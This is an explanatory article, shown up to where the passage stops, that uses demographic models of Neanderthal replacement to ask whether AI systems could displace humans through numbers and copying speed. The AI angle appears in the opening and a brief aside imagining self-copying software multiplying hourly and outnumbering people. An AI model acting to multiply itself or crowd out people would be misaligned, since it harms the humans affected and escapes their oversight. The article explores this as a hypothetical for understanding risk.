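# Could AI replace humans by numbers and copying speed? Lessons from models of Neanderthal replacement

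## How small differences in growth add up, and how long replacement takes

In competitive replacement, one population takes over another's means of living until the other disappears. A population can replace another without having stronger or cleverer members if it is larger or if its members leave slightly more descendants, and several researchers have explained the disappearance of the Neanderthals this way. A computer can start another copy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in far less time than people need to raise a child, which raises the question of whether AI systems could displace people through numbers and copying speed even if each system were no abler than a person. The same arithmetic applies to both cases, and the Neanderthals are the easier one to start with.

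Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*), lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*). Modern humans arriving from Africa interbred with them, and *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* puts the Neanderthal share in the ancestry of present-day non-Africans at 2–3%. Estimates of how long the two groups overlapped depend on the area and the dating. A team led by Thomas Higham of Oxford dated about 200 samples from 40 sites and estimated 2,600 to 5,400 years for Europe (HeritageDaily, 2014, *Neanderthals ‘overlapped’ with modern humans for up to 5,400 years*). Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) write in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* that more recent fossil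 finds suggest 5,000 to 6,000 years, and possibly as many as 14,000. Their own estimate, for France and northern Spain alone, is 1,400 to 2,900 years. In northwestern Europe the overlap began around 47,000 years ago, but dates on bone tools from Belgium suggest that the two groups never lived there at the same time (Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, 2026).

The *demographic edge* of one population over another is the difference between their growth rates per head over a stated unit of time. A *generation* is the time from one round of reproduction to the next. For Neanderthals and early modern humans that is about 25 years, the value used in the simulations of *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*. The AI counterpart of an individual is an *instance*, one running copy of an AI model, and all instances that descend from the same model or training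 recipe form a *lineage*. What counts as a generation for AI is less obvious. It could be the *copying time* (the time needed to start another instance on existing hardware), the time needed to train a successor model, or the *hardware doubling time* (the time in which the world's stock of AI *compute* doubles). Compute is the processing capacity of chips, and it limits how many instances can run at once.

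### The replacement law

Let C be the number of newcomers and N the number of residents, with growth rates per head of g(C) and g(N). Over a short interval the first population grows by the fraction g(C) × dt and the second by g(N) × dt, so the ratio C/N grows by the fraction [g(C) − g(N)] × dt. Only the difference, the edge, remains. If the edge stays constant, compounding gives

ratio at time t = starting ratio × exp(edge × t)

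and, solved for time,

replacement time = ln(end ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ edge.

In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, the physicist J. C. Flores derives the same law from a model with births, deaths and crowding. Both populations have the same birth rate, which falls as the land fills up. The newcomers die at a slightly lower rate, sβ, where β is the residents' death rate and s is just under 1. Since crowding lowers both birth rates equally, it cancels out of the ratio of the two populations, leaving the newcomers with a growth advantage of β(1 − s).

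If newcomers start at 1 for every 10 residents and end at 1,000 for every resident, the ratio of newcomers to residents grows 10,000-fold. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. With a growth advantage of 2% per generation, the change takes 9.2 ÷ 0.02, or about 460 generations, which is 11,500 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 2% per year, it takes about 460 years, or 18 generations.

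An edge of 2% per generation is far smaller than an edge of 2% per year. If resident couples raise an average of two children who have children themselves, an edge of 2% per generation means that newcomer couples raise 2.04, or one more child for every 25 couples. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, point out that small advantages may be invisible in the archaeological record. An edge of 2% per year compounds to about 65% over a generation, or 3.3 surviving children per couple against 2. A population that doubles every cycle while its rival stays the same size needs just over 13 cycles for the whole 10,000-fold change. That takes about 330 years for people and 13 hours for software that copies itself once an hour, provided there are enough idle chips to run the copies.

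Because replacement time depends on the logarithm of the ratio, starting numbers matter much less than the edge does. Newcomers who begin at 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10 need another 115 generations at 2%, which is a quarter more time. Halving the edge doubles the time. With no edge, the ratio stays where it began, however lopsided, except for *drift*, which is change in relative size due to chance alone.

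The size of modern humans' head start in numbers is uncertain. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* uses a Neanderthal population of only a few thousand, one or two orders of magnitude smaller than that of *Homo sapiens*. If we should count the whole species rather than just the first bands to reach Europe, a 2% growth advantage per generation would bring the ratio to 1,000 to 1 in 230 generations from a start of 10 to 1, or in 115 generations from 100 to 1.

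The end point is also a convention, because an exponential never reaches zero. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is a reasonable place to stop. Simulations by Kolodny and Feldman, which the same paper cites, assume 5,000 to 70,000 people in Europe, counting both groups. At 1,000 to 1, that leaves between 5 and 70 Neanderthals, a band or two at most, and a bad winter could kill them. Other conventions give very different answers. Flores defines the extinction time as 1 ÷ edge and sets it equal to the 5,000 to 10,000 years he takes the extinction to have lasted. In that time, the ratio changes only by a factor of 2.7. With an edge that small, a 10,000-fold change would take 46,000 to 92,000 years.

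The same law also gives the growth advantage that each estimate of the overlap would require, if the ratio went from 1 in 10 at the start of the overlap to 1,000 to 1 at its end.

| Area and source | Overlap in years | Generations of 25 years | Edge required per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and northern Spain (Djakovic and colleagues) | 1,400–2,900 | 56–116 | 8–16% |
| Europe, dating of 2014 (HeritageDaily) | 2,600–5,400 | 104–216 | 4–9% |
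| Europe, recent fossils (Djakovic and colleagues) | 5,000–6,000 | 200–240 | 4–5% |
| Europe, longest estimate (Djakovic and colleagues) | 14,000 | 560 | 1.6% |

The required edge varies tenfold, so the dates alone do not determine it. The bottom row is probably the least useful, because it rests on a single milk tooth from Grotte Mandrin in southeastern France. The tooth comes from a layer about 54,000 years old, and Djakovic and colleagues find no sign of modern humans in France for the next 12,000 years or more. For most of that time, Neanderthals in the area had no modern humans to compete with. A continental figure also includes the time newcomers took to spread, during which many Neanderthals had yet to meet them. Local replacement was presumably faster, which points towards the larger edges. A correction to the radiocarbon calendar points the same way. The radiocarbon clock seems to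 have run almost twice as fast as it should between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, so the transition may have been shorter than older dates implied.

### Being outnumbered and being replaced

The law determines only the ratio of the two populations, not their sizes. If residents grow by 1% per generation and newcomers by 3%, the newcomers' edge is again 2%, and after 460 generations they again outnumber the residents 1,000 to 1. But the residents have also multiplied a hundredfold, so they are a tiny minority even though there are more of them than ever before. AI instances could likewise come to outnumber people a thousand to one without the human population shrinking.

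A population shrinks only if its own growth rate falls below zero. The usual explanation for such a fall is *carrying capacity*, the largest population that the available resources can support. Ecologists often model it with the logistic equation, which *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* applies to human hunters and their prey. Growth per head equals r × (1 − H/K), where H is the population, K is the carrying capacity and r is the growth rate when there is ample room. The population grows at nearly r when it is far below K, stops growing at K, and declines above K.

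In Flores's model, two populations share the same food and land, and each individual uses the same amount. The residents stop growing when the combined population reaches their carrying capacity. The newcomers die slightly less often, so their carrying capacity is slightly higher and they can still grow at that density. Suppose the land could support 10,000 residents or 10,200 newcomers. In his equations, this corresponds to an advantage of 2% per generation if the residents' death rate is one per generation and the birth rate on empty land is twice that. The newcomers keep multiplying after the total passes 10,000, and from then on the residents' births no longer cover their deaths. While newcomers make up a tenth of the total, the residents decline by only about 0.2% per generation. As the newcomers take over, the decline approaches the full 2%, which halves the remaining residents about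 every 35 generations until none are left.

That result assumes that *resource overlap*, the degree to which two populations need the same limited resources, is complete. In that case the competitive exclusion principle applies, which Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023) state in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* as the rule that complete competitors cannot coexist over the long term. With less overlap, the outcome can change. If each newcomer takes up only half as much of the residents' room as another resident would, and each resident has the same effect on the newcomers, the standard equations for two competing species settle at about 6,500 residents and 6,900 newcomers, so both groups survive. Crowding no longer cancels out of the ratio between the groups, because each group crowds itself more than it crowds the other. When residents become scarce, they therefore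 grow faster than the newcomers, and the newcomers' edge vanishes long before the residents are gone. The whole replacement law thus depends on an assumption about shared resources, because it requires that edge to stay constant.

There is some evidence that the pace of replacement in Europe depended on food. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues divided the continent into 16 regions, dated the toolkits associated with Neanderthals and modern humans, and estimated how much game the land could support. The two groups overlapped for longer where the land could support more small and medium-sized herbivores. In the lower Danube basin, which was rich in game, the overlap lasted at least 4,800 years. This is consistent with the groups competing for the same food, though the regions are few and the dates are often uncertain by several thousand years.

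In the same data, not every disappearance looks like a replacement. In a quarter of the regions, the Neanderthal toolkits ended before those of modern humans began. Plant productivity there was on average 27% lower than in the regions where the toolkits overlapped, and it fluctuated more. A falling carrying capacity can push growth below zero even without a competitor. Genetic evidence does not settle how much each cause contributed. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, infer a steep fall in the Neanderthals' effective population size, roughly the number of individuals who breed, from about 45,000 years ago to a low near 42,000. Modern humans were already in parts of Europe by then, and the climate was also unstable. The two causes may have worked together. In simulations from November 2026, described in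 RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*, spreading modern humans could make Neanderthal setbacks irreversible by occupying the territories where a shrunken population might have recovered.

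## Models in which a small demographic difference removes the Neanderthals

In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow wrote a chapter on the demography of Neanderthal extinction in the book *The Human Revolution*. Other writers usually cite it for the result that Neanderthals would have died out in about 30 generations if their mortality was 2% higher than that of modern humans. Whether that is possible depends on what the 2% refers to. An advantage of 2% per generation multiplies the ratio of newcomers to residents by only 1.8 in 30 generations, so residents who began by outnumbering newcomers 10 to 1 would still outnumber them by more than 5 to 1. Under the replacement law, going from one newcomer per 10 residents to 1,000 newcomers per resident in that time requires an advantage of about 31% per generation, or 1.2% per year.

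### The unit of Zubrow's 2%

Scholars who describe Zubrow's work disagree about where the figure comes from. French, in *Demography and the Palaeolithic archaeological record*, credits the 1989 chapter. French says Zubrow used stable population models, which calculate the growth rate and age structure a population settles into when its birth and death rates at each age stay the same. In these models, raising Neanderthal mortality by 1–2% led to extinction in as little as 30 generations, which French equates with about 1,000 years.

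Roberts and Bricher (2018), in *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics*, describe the same chapter differently. In their summary, Zubrow varied the two populations' starting sizes, their growth rates, the rate at which one replaced the other and the probability that they met. Contact always harmed the Neanderthals. In more than 300 trials, they almost always died out between 2,500 and 7,500 years after contact, and both groups survived for a reasonable number of generations only under a small set of values. Roberts and Bricher attribute the "about 2% higher" mortality to another chapter by Zubrow, which they date to 2000. In that model, which included age structure and relative fertility, extinction took between 1,000 and 7,500 years.

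Neither account gives a unit for the 2%, and it remains unknown because, according to Roberts and Bricher, Zubrow did not reveal the equations of the 1989 model. The replacement law can still rule out some possible meanings. If an extra risk of death is the same at every age, it lowers a population's yearly growth rate by exactly that risk, so we can convert different meanings of "2% higher mortality" into an edge. The times below are for the same 10,000-fold change in the ratio and assume 25-year generations.

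| Possible meaning | Edge | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Two more deaths a year per 100 people | 2% per year | 460 years |
| One more death a year per 100 people (the low end of French's range) | 1% per year | 920 years |
| Two more deaths per 100 people in each five-year age class | 0.4% per year | 2,300 years |
| Two more deaths per 100 children, if half would otherwise reach adulthood | 4% per generation | 5,600 years |
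| A death rate higher by a fiftieth, with average lives of 35 years | 0.06% per year | 16,100 years |

One or two extra deaths per 100 people can produce an extinction within about 1,000 years only if they occur every year. "Per year" is therefore the most likely unit for the 30-generation result, although the longer times that Roberts and Bricher report would also fit an increase per age class or per childhood. Zubrow may have started from other numbers or defined extinction differently, but this makes little difference to the conclusion, because even if the two populations began at equal size, reaching a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in 30 generations would take an advantage of 23% per generation.

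*Interbreeding conditions for explaining Neandertal DNA in living humans* (Neves, 2018) assumes that modern humans have 1 + h children for every Neanderthal child, and uses values of h between 1% and 20% per generation. In a mixed population of 1,000 that starts out half Neanderthal, even a 20% advantage takes about 38 generations to reduce the number of Neanderthals below one.

The difference in mortality is large on the yearly reading. People who live 35 years on average die at a rate of about 2.9 per 100 a year. One more death per 100 each year cuts the average life to 26 years, and two more cut it to 21. French makes a similar point about Zubrow's result, that small demographic differences can grow into large discrepancies in mortality and life expectancy. A reader who takes "2% higher mortality" to mean that Neanderthals died at almost the same rate as their neighbours has probably badly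 misunderstood the model.

A later model by Sørensen, from 2011, which follows births and deaths year by year, has the same problem. French reports that 1% fewer deaths from childbirth and hunting was enough for modern humans to grow in number through the harsh climate of about 45,000 years ago, but does not specify whether this means one death in a hundred or one percentage point. Roberts and Bricher stress that Sørensen also concluded that neither food shortage nor climate change could explain the extinction, and that an infectious disease carried by modern humans was a probable cause.

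### Flores's model, step by step

Flores printed his equations and measured his rates per year, so there is no such doubt about his model. With N for the number of Neanderthals and C for the number of early modern humans, they are

dN/dt = N × (F − β)

dC/dt = C × (F − sβ)

F = α − δ × (N + C).

Here β is again the Neanderthals' death rate, and Flores calls s the parameter of similarity. The shared birth rate F equals α on empty land and falls by δ for every person added in either group.

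Because F cancels out of the ratio, only the newcomers' constant advantage of β(1 − s) remains. Integrating it gives

N/C = A × exp(−β(1 − s)t),

where A is the ratio of Neanderthals to newcomers at the start. Neither α nor δ appears in this solution. Richer land would support more people of both kinds, but it would not change the pace at which one kind replaced the other.

The equations have three states in which nothing changes. The first is empty land, which fills up once anyone arrives. The second is a population of Neanderthals alone, at (α − β)/δ, which can last indefinitely without newcomers but is upset by even a single band of them. The third, and the only stable one, is a population of newcomers alone, at (α − sβ)/δ. No mixed state exists for any s below 1, because F cannot equal both β and sβ.

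Flores estimates s from his definition of the extinction time, 1 ÷ (β(1 − s)), so 1 − s equals the average lifetime divided by the extinction time. With an average lifetime of 30 years and an extinction time of 10,000 years, the difference in death rates is 0.3%. With 40 years and 5,000 years, it is 0.8%. These two cases give his published range for s, from 0.992 to 0.997.

Over Flores's extinction time, however, the ratio changes only by a factor of e, so Neanderthals who began with a lead of 10 to 1 still have a lead of almost 4 to 1. His solution also gives a better estimate, though the following figures are recalculations that do not appear in his paper. For a 10,000-fold change in the ratio, 1 − s equals 9.2 times the average lifetime divided by the time available. With lives of 35 years and 7,500 years to complete the change, the difference in death rates is 4.3%, and s is about 0.957.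 Flores's extreme values for lifetime and duration give differences between 2.8% and 7.4%. His estimate of the difference was therefore too small by a factor of nine.

The corrected difference is still small. If Neanderthals lived 35 years on average, newcomers would have lived about 36 years and 7 months. The newcomers' advantage is 0.12% per year, or 3% per generation, a tenth of what replacement in Zubrow's 30 generations would require. Flores also compared the number of blows per stage in making a Neanderthal flint knife and a later Cro-Magnon one, and found the ratio, 0.995, "curiously close" to his value of s. It is not close to the corrected value, and there was no reason to expect knife-making and death rates to have the same ratio.

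Neves thinks that even a much smaller advantage would have been too large. Modern humans and Neanderthals seem to have alternately occupied some caves in Israel for a very long time. If modern humans had an advantage of 1% per generation, the model predicts that Neanderthals would have vanished from the area in about 700 generations, or 17,000 years, starting from equal numbers in a population of 1,000. Neves considers this too soon and therefore prefers a model without any advantage. But the long alternation is evidence against an advantage only if the two groups shared the area continuously, as the model assumes. If each moved in after the other had left, they were not competing for most of that time. We also can't infer from a long stalemate in Israel what advantage modern humans had in Europe tens of thousands of years later.

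The work of Roberts and Bricher gives a different reason for doubt. They modelled changes in the numbers of Neanderthals, modern humans and a shared prey such as reindeer. They ran four simulations, each with a different cause of extinction, and in all four the Neanderthals disappeared within 5,000 years of modern humans' arrival. A model's success in reproducing the known outcome is therefore poor evidence for the cause its builder put in, and this applies to Flores's model too.

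Roberts and Bricher also conjecture that a higher death rate was probably not enough by itself, whereas a small advantage in using resources, or slightly more harm to Neanderthals from direct contact, could have been enough. This conclusion seems to depend a good deal on the structure of their equations. Each population has its own crowding limit, and the two affect each other only through the prey and direct interference. As long as births exceed deaths, a somewhat higher death rate mainly slows the Neanderthals' growth towards their own limit. In Flores's model, by contrast, both peoples crowd the same land equally, so the group with fewer deaths fills the space that the other leaves.

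### A slow decline with no competitor

In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) asked how small a change in births or deaths could have ended the Neanderthals. Their model included no modern humans. It followed only women, in 35 age classes and three regions of Europe, with some migration of young people between regions. The starting population was 35,000 women, half of a published maximum of 70,000 Neanderthals. Nobody knows Neanderthal birth and death rates, so the team took typical values from hunter-gatherers and great apes and adjusted them so that the population was roughly stable. Each year the computer drew new rates at random around those averages.

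The team then lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20, who were having their first children and made up about a tenth of the female population. In large mammals, the fertility of first-time mothers is among the first things to fall when food runs short. The team ran 10,000 simulations for each setting and counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000.

| Daughters per year, women aged 18–20 | Cut in fertility | Probability of extinction | Average time to extinction |
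|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1415 | none | 0.26 | – |
| 0.1376 | 2.7% | 0.53 | 11,242 years |
| 0.1350 | about 5% | 0.75 | 7,134 years |
| 0.1300 | 8% | 0.93 | 4,811 years |

Random good and bad years wiped out more than a quarter of the simulated populations even without any cut. The smallest cut doubled that share, to just over half. Only the 8% cut made extinction nearly certain. The cuts may also have been larger in one region than the headline figures. One of the paper's tables gives the eastern Neanderthals a baseline of 0.17 daughters, which would make their smallest cut 19%, while another gives 0.1415 for all three regions.

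A simple calculation of exponential decline gives times within about a tenth of the simulated averages. Women aged 18 to 20 bear about one in seven of the daughters in the model, so cutting their fertility by 2.7% lowers total births by about 0.4%. At a decline of 0.4% per generation, a population takes about 12,000 years to shrink from 35,000 to 5,000. The 8% cut lowers births by about 1.1%, which shortens the time to about 4,400 years.

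A small drop in infant survival has much the same effect. When Degioanni and colleagues reduced the share of infants who survive their first year by 0.4%, from 72% to 71.7%, the population went extinct in 10,000 years. A 1% reduction shortened this to almost 6,000 years. When they cut the yearly survival of adults by 10%, to represent war or an epidemic, the population collapsed almost at once. This cut acted faster partly because it was larger and partly because it applied every year of adult life, whereas each person passes through infancy only once. Over 25 years, a loss of 10% a year leaves only 7 people in 100.

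Degioanni and colleagues conclude from that collapse that disease or violence on such a scale would have removed the Neanderthals faster than the archaeological record allows. Their result rules out an extra loss of a tenth of all adults every year, but not an epidemic once a century, which could kill many people and still produce a slow decline on average.

The extinction times depend heavily on how extinction is defined. A fall from 35,000 women to 5,000 is only sevenfold. At the same average pace, a thousandfold decline, to 35 women, would take 17,000 years with the largest fertility cut and 40,000 with the smallest. The team justifies the threshold by treating 5,000 as a minimum viable population, below which extinction is certain. Yet French cites an estimate, co-written by Degioanni, of between 5,000 and 70,000 living Neanderthals. The simulation starts at the top of that range and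 counts the population as extinct at the bottom. Genetic estimates also make it doubtful that 5,000 was a point of no return. *Not by demography alone* (Currie and Meneganzin, 2022) describes the fall in numbers as a long-term decline and cites a study that puts the Neanderthals' effective population at 1,000 to 5,000. The total population would have been larger than the effective one, but Neanderthals evidently lasted a long time in small, scattered groups.

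A further assumption, that birth and death rates do not respond to population size, matters more for the comparison with replacement. When real hunter-gatherers become fewer, each of them should find more game, and better-fed women tend to have more children. A 0.4% cut in births would then reduce the population only a little before it stabilized. For the decline to continue over 400 generations, something must keep using up the food that the missing people would have eaten, or the food supply itself must keep shrinking. Degioanni and colleagues suggest that fertility fell because of food stress, caused by either the climate or competition with modern humans. If competition was the cause, their simulation and Flores's model describe different aspects of the same process.

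### Could fossils reveal so small a gap?

In *Late Pleistocene adult mortality patterns and modern human establishment* (2011), the anthropologist Erik Trinkaus compared the ages at death of Neanderthals and early modern humans. Among those who lived to 20, the proportion who died before 40 was about the same in both groups. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Longevity unlikely to have aided early modern humans*, Trinkaus concluded that any demographic advantage of modern humans must have come from higher fertility, lower mortality among the young, or both.

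Other fossil evidence suggests the opposite. *Older age becomes common late in human evolution* (2004) used tooth wear to sort adults from four successive hominid groups into younger and older, and found a significant increase in longevity between all the groups. Both studies depend on which bones survived and on how well researchers can estimate an adult's age from them. Trinkaus accepts that the samples are biased, probably by preservation, errors in estimating age and, above all, the demands of a mobile life. Old people who could not keep up with the band may have died away from the caves where bones last. Bocquet-Appel and Degioanni's *Neanderthal Demographic Estimates* (2013) gives another reason for caution. Neanderthals seem to have had much the same biological life history as modern humans, including the potential maximum lifespan, but the pattern of deaths after 45 does not match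 the longevity that comparison with other mammals would suggest.

The samples are too small to reveal such a difference, even if every skeleton were perfectly preserved. Suppose adults die at a constant rate, and Neanderthals who reach 20 live another 35 years on average. Then 43.5% of them die before 40. If newcomers' death rates are 4.3% lower, as in the corrected version of Flores's estimate, the share is 42.1%. A researcher would need about 20,000 adult skeletons from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Palaeoanthropologists have the remains of a few hundred Neanderthals, many known only from a tooth or a fragment.

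The larger gaps implied by Zubrow's 30 generations would be easier to detect. Detecting one extra death a year per 100 adults would require about 370 skeletons from each group, and detecting two would require about 110. The similar proportions that Trinkaus found are therefore some evidence against the largest of these gaps, at least among adults, but they have almost no bearing on Flores's smaller gap. Consistent with this, Trinkaus concludes that the arrival of modern humans brought only "subtle and paleontologically invisible changes" in demography, and that the fossils do not support a life-history advantage.

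The changes in births and infant deaths that Degioanni and colleagues simulated are even harder to detect. We cannot tell from skeletons how many children a population had, and infants' bones decay easily. Distinguishing 28.3 infant deaths per 100 births from 28.0 would take records of almost 400,000 births in each group, more than many present-day countries register in a year. We would therefore expect to see no difference in the fossils whether or not one existed, so we cannot use them to confirm the cause proposed in these models.

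### What a lower death rate stands for

Currie and Meneganzin object to treating demography as a separate cause of extinction. An extinction is a demographic event, so citing a rise in deaths or a fall in births partly restates what needs explaining. They accept that the Neanderthals' small, disconnected and inbred groups probably made a difference to how and when they disappeared. But they deny that anyone could change those features while leaving competition and environment as they were.

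If modern humans had a death rate 4% below the Neanderthals', as in Flores's model, something must have lowered it, such as warmer clothes, safer hunting or better food. French discusses diet as one possible cause. A varied diet tends to reduce deaths among mothers and infants, and some archaeologists argue that modern humans ate a wider range of foods than Neanderthals. But more recent finds weaken this argument by suggesting that Neanderthals ate far more plants than researchers used to think. French also points out that modern humans may have lived at up to ten times the Neanderthals' density in broadly similar environments. Their greater numbers could help explain why the Neanderthals disappeared, but some adaptive advantage would still have to explain how modern humans became so numerous.

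The models therefore only partly support the idea that numbers and reproduction can decide a contest between equally able groups. They show that the advantage can be far too small for anyone to notice at the time, and that it need not involve intelligence or fighting ability. But each newcomer in Flores's model has an advantage, and Flores describes the newcomers as better adapted to survive. Roberts and Bricher report that Zubrow attributed the extinction to small population size under competition rather than to a lack of adaptive characteristics, but in his model every contact harmed the Neanderthals.

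In one variant of Flores's model, the Neanderthals disappear even if individual newcomers have no advantage. He adds a constant stream of immigrants, m, to the newcomers' equation and finds that the only stable state is still one without Neanderthals. This remains true if s equals 1, so that both peoples have the same birth and death rates. Births then balance deaths at the same density for both groups, and immigration pushes the population slightly above that density. Neither group can replace itself through births, but immigration makes up the loss for the newcomers. If the number arriving in each generation is 2% of the newcomers already settled there, the last Neanderthals decline by about 2% per generation.

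## Simulations that separate numbers from individual advantage

Flores's variant with immigration treats both populations as continuous quantities that grow or shrink by exact percentages. But hunter-gatherers lived in small bands that could die out through bad luck, so one people might have replaced another partly by chance. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) simulates this process. Neither people in the model has an advantage over the other, so only numbers, movement and luck can decide the outcome.

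### Random deaths and a trickle of migrants

The model has two regions, Africa and Europe (which here includes the Levant), each with room for a fixed number of bands. Europe starts full of Neanderthals and Africa full of modern humans. At each step, one random band dies out, and a copy of another random band from the same region takes its place. In the main runs, a band from Africa also reaches Europe once every ten steps on average and joins the draw for the vacancy. A migrant band that loses the draw dies out.

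If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually. If modern humans die out in Europe, another band will eventually arrive from Africa, but no migrants can restore the Neanderthals once they are gone. The population therefore follows a random walk that can stop only at Neanderthal extinction, and it will sooner or later stop there. This holds for any migration rate above zero and any size of the African population.

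Replacement may take a very long time. In a Europe with room for 100 bands, a newly arrived band has a 1 in 100 chance of taking the vacant place, and if it does, its descendants have roughly a 1 in 100 chance of eventually filling the continent. So about 10,000 bands must arrive for one to succeed, and the time to replacement grows with the square of the number of bands. Sant and Valentić (2026), in *From invasion to replacement*, work out the mathematics for a closely related model in which the rival type reappears by mutation instead of migration. They describe a series of failed invasions followed by one that replaces the whole population. Some early invasions do seem to have failed, since the modern human lineages present in the Levant more than 100,000 years ago later died out.

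The model's steps have no fixed length in years, so Kolodny and Feldman measured time by how often an average territory changed hands. They assumed the two peoples coexisted for 12,000 years, and rejected the model if 5% or fewer of its runs ended that quickly. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject it only if a territory changed hands less often than about once in 500 years. Published rates for traditional societies range from 2% to 30% per generation, or once in 1,250 years to once in 83, but these societies are mostly settled farming groups with hundreds or thousands of members. Bangor Daily News' *Humans didn't outsmart the Neanderthals. We just outlasted them* (2017) reports that the vast majority of runs ended within 12,000 years, but that result depends on the assumed rate of turnover, which nobody knows.

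In a second version, bands are arranged in rows and only a neighbour can fill a vacancy. Kolodny and Feldman divided Europe, "somewhat arbitrarily", into ten such rows and followed one of them. The last column below is a recalculation of how often territories would have to change hands for the typical run to take 12,000 years.

| Bands in Europe | Median changes of hands per territory | Years between changes |
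|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 430 |
| 200 | 110 | 110 |
| 300 | 250 | 48 |
| 400 | 442 | 27 |
| 500 | 694 | 17 |

It is hard to believe that bands lost their land every 17 years, so the neutral explanation works best if Europe held few bands. A hundred bands of 50 people make 5,000, the bottom of the usual range of population estimates. For the top of the range, 70,000, Kolodny and Feldman keep the number of groups low by assuming 1,000 people in each. With 50 people in each, there would be 1,400 bands, and by the same scaling the first version of the model would fail unless territories changed hands at least once every 36 years or so.

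### The same contest with and without an advantage

Shultz and colleagues built a single model to compare the effects of chance and advantage. A hundred bands stand in a row, Neanderthals on the left and modern humans on the right. In each cycle, every band has a 1% chance of dying and being replaced by a copy of a neighbouring band. Most deaths don't change the number of bands on each side, because both neighbours belong to the same people. The two peoples compete for a vacancy only at the border, where modern humans win with a probability that the researchers set. A probability of 0.5 gives neither side an advantage. Either side can die out, and the team ran each setting 1,000 times.

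When neither people has an individual advantage, each one's chance of winning equals its starting share of the bands. A people with 50 of the 100 bands wins half the time, and one with 70 wins 70% of the time. The border moves back and forth at random, and the average number of moves before it reaches one end is the product of the two peoples' starting numbers of bands. For an even start, that is 50 × 50, or 2,500 moves. The border moves about once in 100 cycles, so this takes about 250,000 cycles on average.

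A slight bias at the border changes the result a great deal. These figures come from the formulas in the paper's supplement.

| Chance of winning a contested place | Relative advantage | Wins from 50 bands of 100 | Wins from 10 bands of 100 | Cycles needed from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 50% | 10% | 250,000 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 88% | 34% | 190,000 |
| 0.52 | 8% | 98% | 55% | 120,000 |
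| 0.55 | 22% | over 99.9% | 87% | 50,000 |

The second column matters because 0.55 looks close to 0.5 but means that modern humans win 55 contested places for every 45 that Neanderthals win, or 22% more. Shultz and colleagues call the difference relatively small, but it is large compared with the few per cent difference in mortality that Flores's model requires. But it isn't directly comparable with a 22% advantage per generation, because only bands at the border benefit from it.

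To judge whether the times are plausible, Shultz and colleagues assume that the replacement took 10,000 years. An average band would then last 20 years at 0.55, but only 4 years with equal sides, which is too short for a child to grow up. They conclude that chance is too slow. If bands lasted 20 years, replacement by chance would take 50,000 years of continuous contact.

This argument depends heavily on the single long row. Even with the 22% advantage, each territory changes hands 500 times, so if a band held its land for 500 years, the favoured side would need 250,000 years to win. With equal sides, each territory changes hands 2,500 times, compared with 28 in Kolodny and Feldman's shortest rows, although their Europe has twice as many bands. Much of this gap arises because the time a border takes to drift across a row grows with the square of the row's length. Nobody knows how many bands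 deep the real frontier was. The model's comparison between equal and unequal sides is more reliable. In the same landscape, a 22% advantage makes replacement five times as fast and almost certain.

### Is one-way migration a hidden advantage?

Shultz and colleagues also object to the starting conditions, calling one-way migration and a larger initial population "undeclared proxies" for fitness. If modern humans could settle in Europe but Neanderthals could not settle in Africa, something must explain the difference. It was probably not a physical barrier, since modern humans moved back from Europe to the Horn of Africa about 30,000 years ago. In Shultz and colleagues' own model, when neither side has an advantage, Neanderthals repeatedly push deep into modern human territory before they disappear, but archaeologists have found no Neanderthal fossils or tools in Africa.

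Kolodny and Feldman have a fairly good answer, because they also ran the model with migration in both directions. If bands in both regions are equally likely to migrate, the odds in favour of modern humans are close to the square of the population ratio. For example, if Africa has twice as many bands as Europe, the odds are about 4 to 1. They then gave Africa 500 bands and Europe 50, and made each European band ten times as likely to send out migrants, so that equal numbers moved each way. Neanderthals won about 10% of these runs. They started with 50 of the 550 bands, or 9%, so the result is about what Shultz and colleagues' formula predicts.

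That leaves the question of why Africa had more people. Shultz and colleagues are inclined to see a larger population as a sign of higher fitness. But a population can also be larger because it has more land, even if its members would raise no more children than Neanderthals in the same valley. A defender of the neutral model can reasonably argue that this was true of Africa, which is much bigger than Europe.

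The defence is weaker if modern humans also lived more densely on similar land. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, simulates an earlier expansion of a population related to modern humans into Europe, between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago. Both peoples have the same intrinsic growth rate, but a patch of land supports 40 newcomers or 20 residents, so crowding removes the residents, as in Flores's model. In Reich's equations, the newcomers' advantage in a crowded patch is 25% to 50% per generation. This advantage exists because each newcomer needs half as much land, although it looks like an advantage in numbers.

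Part of the disagreement is about the word "fitness". Shultz and colleagues define it by how often a type replicates, and they say it does not imply cognitive, physical or moral superiority. Under this definition, a people could be fitter because its women had children at shorter intervals. Their objection therefore shows that a neutral model leaves the source of the migrants unexplained, but not that the winners were more capable. Kolodny accepts something close to this. He told the Bangor Daily News that the model does not disprove a selective advantage, but that without one "the end result would have been the same". That is true if the migration continued for long enough and Neanderthals could not reverse it.

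### A head start, an inflow and faster reproduction

These models contain three different advantages, which discussions of "winning by numbers" tend to merge.

When two sides are otherwise equal, each side's chance of winning equals its starting share of the bands, so a side that starts with 90 of 100 bands wins nine times in ten. As under the replacement law, starting numbers matter less when one side reproduces faster. With a 22% advantage at the border, even a side that starts with 10 of the 100 bands usually wins.

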